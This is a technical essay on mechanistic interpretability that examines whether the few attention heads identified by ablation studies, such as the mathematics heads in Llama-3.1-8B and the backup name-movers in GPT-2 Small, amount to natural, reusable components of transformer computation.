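# Whether small sets of important attention heads show that transformers have natural, reusable components

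## Attention heads, circuits and the claim of a true basis

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

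Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. They have repeatedly found that when they switch off a handful of attention heads, the model loses one ability but keeps most of the others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports such task-specific heads and a search method that exploits how few they are. One could conclude from these results that a transformer's computation has a true basis, meaning a single correct set of units that researchers could identify with enough work, rather than one useful description among several. Whether the findings support that conclusion depends on what a head is and what switching it off measures.

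### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every head and every MLP reads from it through one linear projection and adds its result back through another. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

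The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never interact. Space is still scarce, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues expected this bottleneck to make the stream's contents unusually hard to interpret.

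### One head, step by step

Let $X$ be the residual stream at a layer's input, a matrix with one row $x_i$ per token. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed after training. This notation follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The head first computes a query $x_i W_Q$ and a key $x_i W_K$ for every token, both short vectors of length $d_h$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for the pair. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and puts them through a softmax, which yields positive weights that sum to one:

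$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

The condition $j \le i$ means that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern, and its row $i$ gives the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to each position.

The head then computes a value $x_j W_V$ for every token, averages the values using the weights in $A$, and maps the result back to the width of the stream with $W_O$. For all positions at once:

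$$\mathrm{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

The attention layer adds up its $H$ heads, and the sum goes into the stream:

$$X' = X + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h X\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each layer. Many descriptions of attention instead stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives the same result as summing the heads' separate outputs. The sum is more useful here because a researcher can delete one term and leave the other heads in that layer unchanged. Heads in later layers do change, since their input is the altered stream.

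The four matrices enter the calculation only in pairs. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$, the QK part, determines where the head attends. The product $W_V W_O$, the OV part, determines what the head copies from the attended position and writes to the current one. To see how far the two parts separate, Elhage and colleagues proposed running a model once to record all the attention patterns and again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

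The split also means that one head cannot always carry out exactly the operation that the training text calls for. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV part works only on the attended word, "keep", so it promotes both endings in either place. The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

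### An induction head at work

The best-understood example of heads working together is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which the model should predict "sat".

In preparation, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the token before it and copies information about that token into the current position. At "sat" it attends to "cat", so the residual stream at "sat" now holds information about both tokens, including that "cat" came just before "sat".

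The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final "cat", its query encodes the current token. Its keys encode the token before each position, which the previous-token head wrote there. The query "cat" therefore matches the key at "sat", and the head attends there. Its OV part copies the attended token, which raises the logit for "sat". Once the text reads "The cat sat", the same two steps promote "on", so the model can repeat a whole passage.

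Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. It needs two layers, so one-layer models have no induction heads. The mechanism does not depend on which tokens are involved. When the researchers gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually follow which were no help.

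This is among the cleanest mechanistic findings, but it needed a correction. There was a bug in the code for the diagram that measured how strongly heads in the two layers compose. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account describes the minimal way to build an induction head, and trained models often use something more elaborate.

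The weights of larger models are much harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On repeated random sequences, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token will come next. Heads meet this definition to varying degrees, though a clear subset scores far above chance. They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in large ones.

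### Circuits and ablation

The previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit, a set of model components and their connections that carry out one behaviour. To test whether a component matters to a behaviour, researchers use ablation, replacing the component's output with something uninformative and measuring how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, while mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of other inputs, which removes whatever varies with the input and keeps the constant part.

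The choice of ablation method affects the result. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a model into internal states it never reaches in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state rather than the missing information. Mean ablation is milder, but the experimenter has to choose which inputs to average over.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a typical zero ablation. The experimenters had models predict synthetic token sequences from context, then set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. As a control, the experimenters ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds, and accuracy hardly changed. This rules out the possibility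 that removing any set of heads of that size would have had the same effect. Induction heads are therefore important for this task, but only in the sense that ablating them clearly lowers performance on it.

### Features, bases and superposition

Heads are one candidate for the units of a transformer's computation, and features are another. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. This definition is loose, and Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on one.

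In mathematics, a basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to give each vector in a space. The residual stream has no preferred basis, because the whole stream can be rotated without changing the model's behavior if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything. MLP neurons are different, because each passes through its own nonlinear function, so a rotation would change the result. Attention heads also have real boundaries, since each has its own softmax, but the designers fixed those boundaries before training. Training may lead a head to perform one operation or several, or spread a single operation over many heads.

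One reason to expect untidy components is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The term comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that detected cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, instead of giving it a dedicated neuron. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The overlap can also be slight, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, are one attempt to undo the overlap.

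### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* also contains the best-known statement of the hope for a general catalogue of parts. Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" (the universality hypothesis). They called all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

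Their evidence for universality was modest, and they called it anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four vision networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). As they pointed out, similar activity in two networks would not prove that the networks share a feature, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same images and still be different features. A proper demonstration would show the same features forming in many models, and then the same pattern of weights connecting them.

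How research should proceed depends on how far universality holds. If it held in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", observed and catalogued across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned afresh for each model.

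It is not obvious what it would mean for the same attention head to recur in different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same thing in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data. Any claim that two models share a head therefore has to rest on something other than the head's position. Trott regards induction heads as promising candidates, partly because heads that fit the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, and partly because copying from earlier text is so directly useful for predicting the next token. That usefulness also makes induction heads a favourable case, so success with them may not carry over to heads with less obvious uses.

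### Four claims about a head

Discussions of small sets of attention heads often conflate four claims: that a head is important, that it does one describable job, that the model reuses it, and that it belongs to the one correct way of dividing up the model's computation. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the following sections cover them in turn.

Importance is the easiest property of attention heads to show. An ablation with a good control can establish it, but only for the model and task tested and the value used to replace the heads' output.

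Whether a head does one describable job depends on how it handles every input, including inputs unrelated to the task. Ablation removes a head's entire output, so a head with ten jobs, only one of which the task needs, can look the same in the test as a head with a single job. In an analysis cited by Ferrando and colleagues, Krzyzanowski and others examined the top ten features of each head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and judged that only about a tenth of the heads do one thing. A head can also have a clear job but not be important, if another head does the same job. Attention patterns are suggestive but do not settle the question. Trott notes that for heads that attend one token back, the pattern is necessary for the function but not sufficient to establish it.

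A head might do one job but only for one kind of text, such as computer code, so showing that it is reusable requires separate evidence that it does the same thing in several tasks. Finding a head on several lists of important heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because ablating a general-purpose head harms many tasks, which puts it on all of those lists whatever it does.

A head that did one describable job, served several tasks and recurred in independently trained models could reasonably be called a natural component. That still would not show that heads are the true basis, because some pairs of heads can also be treated as units. In the equations of Elhage and colleagues, when a later head copies the output of an earlier one, the pair has a combined attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and a combined OV part. They describe the pair as a "virtual attention head" that operates as a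 unit of its own. Such pairs contributed little in the two-layer model they studied, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the pairs matter more in larger models. Anyone who claims that single heads are the correct units would have to explain why these pairs are not, and ablating single heads does not address that.

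## How researchers find the few heads that matter for a task

Researchers first removed attention heads to see how many a trained model could do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. The model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing any one of only 8 of them changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations got better. Removing many heads together did more harm. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and the language model BERT about 40%, before performance dropped sharply.

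In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model, then continued training the encoder with a penalty for every open gate. This left 10 heads and lowered the model's BLEU score, the usual measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The heads that survived longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or from a verb to its subject. But the encoder was still learning while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. Ten heads were enough for the retrained encoder, but the other 38 may have been useful in the original.

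Both groups wanted to know which heads a model can work without. More recently, researchers have instead looked for a few heads whose removal destroys one particular ability.

### Searching with random knockouts

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, by Anna Bair and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a general method for finding the few heads that matter for a task. The obvious alternative is a greedy search, which zeroes each head in turn, finds the one whose removal lowers the benchmark score most, and repeats the process with that head still zeroed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so finding five heads this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 runs of the benchmark. A faster one-shot version tests each head once, in 1,024 runs, and picks the five whose removal lowers the score most.

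Bair and colleagues instead zero a random set of heads all at once, record the accuracy, and repeat with other random sets. A regression then estimates how much each head contributed to the losses. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The regression, known as the Lasso, solves

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

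Here $M$ is the number of runs and $y$ lists the accuracy in each. The table $\Phi$ has a one in row $i$ and column $j$ if head $j$ was zeroed in run $i$, and a zero otherwise. The accuracy with every head in place is $\beta_0$, and $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from zeroing head $j$. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises the total size of the effects, with a weight $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative $x_j$ go on the list.

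Suppose a model has four heads, A to D, and is known to score 80 when intact. Zeroing A and B in one run lowers the score to 50, and so does zeroing B and C in a second run. One explanation is that B is worth 30 points and the other heads nothing. Another is that A and C are worth 30 points each and the other heads nothing. Both fit the data perfectly, but the effects add up to 30 in the first explanation and 60 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Zeroing each head separately would have taken four runs instead of two.

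The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter for the task. If A and C were worth 30 points each, the regression would wrongly attribute the loss to B. The method also assumes additivity, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If B and D could each stand in for the other, neither run would have shown a loss and the search would have missed both. Bair and colleagues claim only that additivity is a good enough approximation for the few heads that matter. They compared their method with ProxySPEX, which models interactions between heads, and found that removing the heads each method chose damaged mathematical performance almost equally. The comparison was limited because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the budget that its developers had used.

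For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the published search used 100 runs, each on 100 questions and with about 2% of the heads removed. On average, each head was removed in only two runs, along with about twenty others. This gives very little information about each head, so the search works only to the extent that a few heads have large effects. The reduction in runs compared with greedy search is also smaller than the headline figure of up to 50 times, because Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of runs (100, 200 and 300) with three proportions of removed heads, and keeping the combination that does the most damage. Running all nine combinations from scratch would take 1,800 runs, which is more than one-shot greedy search needs.

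### The effect of removing five heads

Bair and colleagues applied the search to three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three Qwen models from Alibaba (3, 7 and 14 billion). They looked for heads specific to four abilities: mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. They tested mathematics mainly with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and coding mainly with MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. To check for wider damage, they averaged scores on four general benchmarks.

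In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five of the 1,024 heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 percentage points, from 78.5%, and lowered the general average by 1.0 point. Zeroing five randomly chosen heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points and scores on every other test by less than 3. Across the six models and four abilities, the drop on the target ability ranged from 6.9 to 80 points, while the drop in the general average never exceeded 3.7.

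Most of the damage to mathematics came from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, counting from zero). Zeroing only these two lowered the score by 35 points. The researchers found the same heads when they searched with Arithmetic, a test of bare calculations. Zeroing the five heads from the GSM8K search lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points, and zeroing the five from the Arithmetic search lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points.

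This transfer is stronger evidence than the small loss on the general benchmarks. All four of those benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so a head needed for any long piece of writing could look specific to mathematics. The arithmetic test is also multiple choice, so the steep fall in its score counts against that explanation. Coding has no equivalent check, because both coding tests require the model to write programs and the detailed results do not give the effect on GSM8K of removing the coding heads.

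The general loss is also low partly because Bair and colleagues removed heads that many abilities depend on, which the search sometimes returned, before measuring the effects. They note that the search does not look for heads that affect only one task. This is true of the regression, but removing the general heads makes the whole procedure favor task-specific ones.

The results for swearing deserve the least weight. They come from twelve prompts, six of which the researchers had also used to find the heads. In Qwen-14B, the average loss was 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 across three repetitions.

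### How far different searches agree

If the five heads were a well-defined set, different searches should find the same ones. Bair and colleagues treated the one-shot greedy list for GSM8K as correct and measured recall, the share of its heads that their own random search also found. With 100 runs, recall of the top five was 0.33, or fewer than two heads on average. With 300 runs, it rose to 0.53.

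Their explanation is that only two heads matter much, so the remaining places on the list go to heads with small effects that are hard to rank. The published lists support this. All four search methods found L16H21 and L15H13 for mathematics, and exactly one head appears on all four lists for each of coding, swearing and rhyming. But the explanation is incomplete, since recall of even the top two heads was only 0.5 with 100 runs.

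The other heads also matter. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and removing the next four as well lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. On rhyming, removing the five heads found by the full greedy search lowered the score by 59.3 points, compared with 34.5 for the five found by the random search. Each ability seems to have one or two heads that any reasonable search will find, while the rest depend on the search. The researchers chose the number five to allow for noise, and it is not a property of the model.

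### What the two mathematics heads read

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), had already worked out what attention heads L16H21 and L15H13 do in simple arithmetic. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B four-token prompts, such as "226 - 68 =". They then used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model shifts towards the answer to the other prompt, the component was carrying information that mattered.

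Few heads had much effect. At the final position, where the model gives its answer, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and L2H2 to the operator, and each head copies that information to the final position. To check that the heads were copying only the number or operator, the researchers blocked all earlier attention into those positions, and the circuit worked as well as before. MLP neurons in the middle and later layers then combine the copied information. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and each slightly raises the logits of the matching answers.

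So a search that used only benchmark scores picked out two heads to which other researchers, using other methods, had assigned a specific function. This is the best evidence that the method finds something real. Another head, L13H18, appears on three of the four GSM8K lists and in the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for multiplication.

The agreement has limits. L2H2 is missing from every mathematics list in Bair and colleagues, although Nikankin and colleagues found it important for all four operations. Bair and colleagues also say the earlier work studied Llama-3.1-8B, but it studied Llama-3-8B, a related model whose training may not be independent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The finding also changes what "mathematics heads" means, because these heads fetch numbers and the calculation happens elsewhere.

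### Necessary but not sufficient

A set of heads is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with that set alone. Zeroing five heads tests whether they are necessary. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues also tested sufficiency by keeping the task-specific heads and zeroing most of the others. The models performed poorly, so they concluded that the heads are necessary but do not form a self-contained circuit.

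Nikankin and colleagues came to a nearly opposite result for simple sums. They kept a few heads and all the MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with its average over arithmetic prompts. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived with a quantity called faithfulness:

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit. The formula compares the circuit $c$ with the whole model $M$ and with a model whose components all give their average output ($\emptyset$). A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Six heads were enough to score 0.97 in addition, 0.98 in subtraction and 0.96 in division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90.

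Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. GSM8K requires a model to understand a short story and write several steps, not just complete a sum. Nikankin and colleagues also kept all the MLPs, which they say do the calculating. And averaging over arithmetic prompts preserves what those prompts have in common, probably including the fact that a number should come next. The six heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLPs and the average output of every other head in place.

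Heads can also look sufficient without being necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a paper on adapting models to low-resource languages, reports tests of a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model kept 69.9% of its accuracy when the experimenters zeroed all the heads outside this set, and lost only 5.6% when they zeroed the set itself. They suggest that other heads duplicate the set's work, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that had been interfering.

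### Errors from setting a head to zero

Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, including the constant part that mean ablation keeps, so the two methods measure different kinds of importance, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), nevertheless calls zero ablation a clear test of necessity.

Zeroing a head's output can badly damage a model even if the head carries no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers would have adapted to that constant during training, so removing it could disrupt them. Zeroing can also put later layers into unusual states. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits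 needed more components to keep working under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Bair and colleagues tested for this by repeating their main experiment with mean ablation. Ablating the five mathematics heads this way lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 under zero ablation, and the general loss was the same. So for these heads, most of the damage comes from losing information that depends on the input. But the researchers had chosen the heads by zeroing them, and they tested only one ability in one model. A search that used mean ablation might have found different heads.

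In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributes to the logit of the correct answer, which does not require removing any heads. On a task that involves finding information in a long text, only a few heads in a given layer contributed much, so sparsity does not seem to be an artefact of zeroing heads.

Coding errors can also distort ablation results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an audit of ablations in GPT-2 Small, describes a natural way to zero a head that mistakenly acts after the layer's output matrix has mixed all the heads together. This removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. With the error fixed, the audit found five heads whose removal hurt performance on a copying task more than removing random heads did, even when the random heads came from the same layers. The effect held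 up on new data, but the heads' specificity to the task was not robust. The random control in Bair and colleagues is weaker because they do not report choosing random heads from the same layers as the mathematics heads.

### Whether larger models localise abilities more

Bair and colleagues state that ablating five heads does substantially more damage in larger models, and suggest that this is because greater capacity lets heads specialise. Their GSM8K results do not show this increase in damage. The last column of the table below is the drop in score divided by the starting score.

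| Model | Starting score (%) | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% |

The smallest Llama model loses the fewest points of the three, but it starts with a far lower score and loses the largest share of it. Qwen-14B loses fewer points than either of the smaller Qwen models, but its result is hard to interpret because its starting score is oddly low. That low score may reflect the format of its answers more than its mathematical ability.

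On coding, the loss shows no clear trend with model size and depends much more on model family. The Llama models all lose between 20% and 23% of their MBPP scores, and the Qwen models all lose more than 90%.

Two points support the claim. First, five heads make up about 0.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B but 1% in Llama-3.2-1B, so if disabling five heads did similar damage to both models, the ability would be more concentrated in the larger one. Second, the mathematics heads transfer better in the larger of two Llama models. Disabling the heads found with GSM8K lowers the 3-billion-parameter model's Arithmetic score by about 54 points, but the 1-billion-parameter model's by only 2. The smallest model may lack heads that serve both kinds of problem, or the search may have failed to find them.

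Bair and colleagues found that model size mattered in a different way for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search found heads whose removal lowered the WMDP score much. In each of the two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head in the first layer reduced scores on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to about the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that these heads handle the format of the questions, since the two benchmarks look very similar. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain the drop, because scores on ARC Challenge, which is also multiple-choice, barely changed.

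### General-purpose heads

The general-purpose heads that Bair and colleagues removed from their lists appeared in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer and usually among the last heads in that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing L1H29 alone lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2% and reduced scores on Arithmetic and the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval to zero. The general average fell by 37.9 points.

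Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K. On MBPP it wrote a function to check whether a number is prime, whatever the question, and on HumanEval it produced a string of backticks. On multiple-choice tests it assigned extremely low probability to every answer. When a model's output breaks down this way, a score of zero is little evidence that the head has anything to do with mathematics or coding.

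Removing a "general-purpose" head can leave some abilities largely intact. For example, removing L1H29 left swearing and rhyming almost unchanged. Removing L1H31, another head in the same layer, hurt GSM8K performance about as much as removing L1H29 did, but it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, compared with 44.8 for L1H29.

It is not clear what these heads do. Bair and colleagues found that one of them, L0H31, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, and suggest that it may help later heads direct attention there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that heads may attend to the start marker when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal, and that what a component writes at that position does not depend on the text. The study therefore leaves the first position unchanged even when it zeroes a component everywhere else. Zeroing may be most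 misleading for general-purpose heads, but Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for the mathematics heads. If mean ablation of L1H29 did little harm, the head would look more like a source of a constant that later layers depend on than a shared piece of computation.

### Heads whose removal helps

Ablation can also raise a score, as Michel and colleagues saw with four heads in 2019. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They zeroed each head separately, kept the ten whose removal seemed to help most, and tested every combination of up to three of those ten. They then tested the best combination on questions they had not used in the search.

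Accuracy rose in all twelve model-benchmark pairs. The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on the same test and 5.2 on MBPP. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points. On MBPP, a gain of 1.6 points is only eight more problems out of 500. No single small gain is convincing, but if the removals had no effect, some of the twelve results should have been negative.

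To explain how successful training could leave a harmful head in place, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a toy model with three heads and two equally weighted tasks. The tasks share an input feature, which the model should ignore in task A and give a weight of $a$ in task B. The model cannot tell the tasks apart when it sets this weight, so the best compromise is $a/2$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each task. The researchers proved that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in a single head. With probability 4/9, the shared feature ends up in a head with neither of the other two features. Removing that head cuts the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to $a^2$. This makes the model worse overall, because it was already at its joint optimum.

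The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it happened in the language models. Nguyen and colleagues say so, and their main results do not include how each removal affects other tasks, where the toy model predicts harm.

These results complicate the use of ablation to measure importance. The change in a benchmark score is a head's net effect across the questions it helps the model answer and those where it interferes. A head with large effects in both directions can therefore score close to zero and look unimportant. Michel and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated importance from the gradient of the loss, so they took the absolute value for each example to keep positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Bair and colleagues' regression uses only total accuracy, and their lists include only the heads with the most negative effects.

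The effect of removing a head can also change sign from one task to another. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the head L0H14 lowered MMLU by 36.7 points and raised the number of swear words by about 40%. Whether that head counts as important, useless or harmful depends on which of the two an experimenter measures.

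## When one computation is spread over several heads

A head can also score close to zero when ablated because another head then performs the same computation. One of the best-documented cases is in the GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model got 79.7% of such sentences right in a test reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

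The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 heads, which fall into seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition by another route. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction, while negative name-movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The last class, eight backup name-movers, contributes much less than the main name-movers unless those are missing.

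Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was faithful, complete and minimal. A circuit is complete if it responds like the whole model when researchers remove the same heads from both, and minimal if every head in it contributes. The results supported the account, but they said the results also pointed to gaps in it. The task does not require so many heads, since a model with one layer and two heads can solve it perfectly if every sentence follows the same template.

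*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate, using the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The margin averages 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name-movers eliminates their direct contribution, but the margin falls only to 2.29 because the backups' direct contribution roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowers the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response to the removal helped cause the recovery.

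Removing the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The 11% drop in the margin from removing three heads alone can therefore make those heads seem less important than they are.

Short lists of important heads tend to leave out most of a group that shares a computation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a search for heads specific to the indirect-object task, which returned seven. Six of them are in the original circuit: three S-inhibition heads, two name-movers and one backup. The search missed the third name-mover and seven of the eight backups. It also left out the heads that detect repetition, but that makes sense in a search for task-specific heads, since they probably serve other tasks too.

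### Why searches miss redundant heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply the answer to a question. Removing either one doesn't affect performance, but removing both lowers it by 60 points. A search that tests heads one at a time will give both an importance score of zero. A greedy search will do no better, because the first round gives no basis for keeping A removed while testing B.

The regression search, which assumes that damage adds up, does slightly better because it sometimes removes both heads in the same run. Say that it removes each head independently in 10% of runs. Among the runs without A, B is also missing in one out of ten, so the average loss is 6 points. Among the runs with A, the loss is always zero. The regression estimates A's effect as the difference:

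$$\mathrm{E}[\text{loss}\mid A\text{ removed}]-\mathrm{E}[\text{loss}\mid A\text{ kept}]=0.1\times 60-0=6$$

Head B gets the same credit as head A, so the regression predicts a loss of 12 points from removing both, but the true loss is 60. (If the regression's baseline is fixed at the intact score, each head gets about 5.5 points.) A third head with no substitute would rank above both A and B even if removing it lost only 7 points. The penalty on effect sizes shrinks the estimates further.

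The problem gets worse when each run removes fewer heads. The published search for mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed about 2% of heads in each of 100 runs. At that rate, A and B would each get about 1.2 points on average, and the expected number of runs that remove both is $100\times 0.02^2=0.04$. About 24 out of 25 such searches would never remove both heads, so they would record no loss.

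This gives no reason to doubt the heads that such searches find. Removing the two main mathematics heads in that model causes large losses, so the rest of the model cannot fully replace them. But heads missing from the list may also be important.

### Looking for backups after the damage

Gong and colleagues proved that the problem is not specific to any one search. They constructed a case in which a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head give identical results on every measurement of the individual head in the intact model, including its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it. A researcher has to change something else first to tell the two apart.

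Their method starts with a set of heads that the researcher already considers important. It measures the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the important set in place and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example of A and B, removing B costs nothing while A is present and 60 points once A is gone, so B's score rises by 60. The same quantity can be written as an interaction:

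$$I_{AB}=L_{AB}-L_A-L_B=60-0-0=60$$

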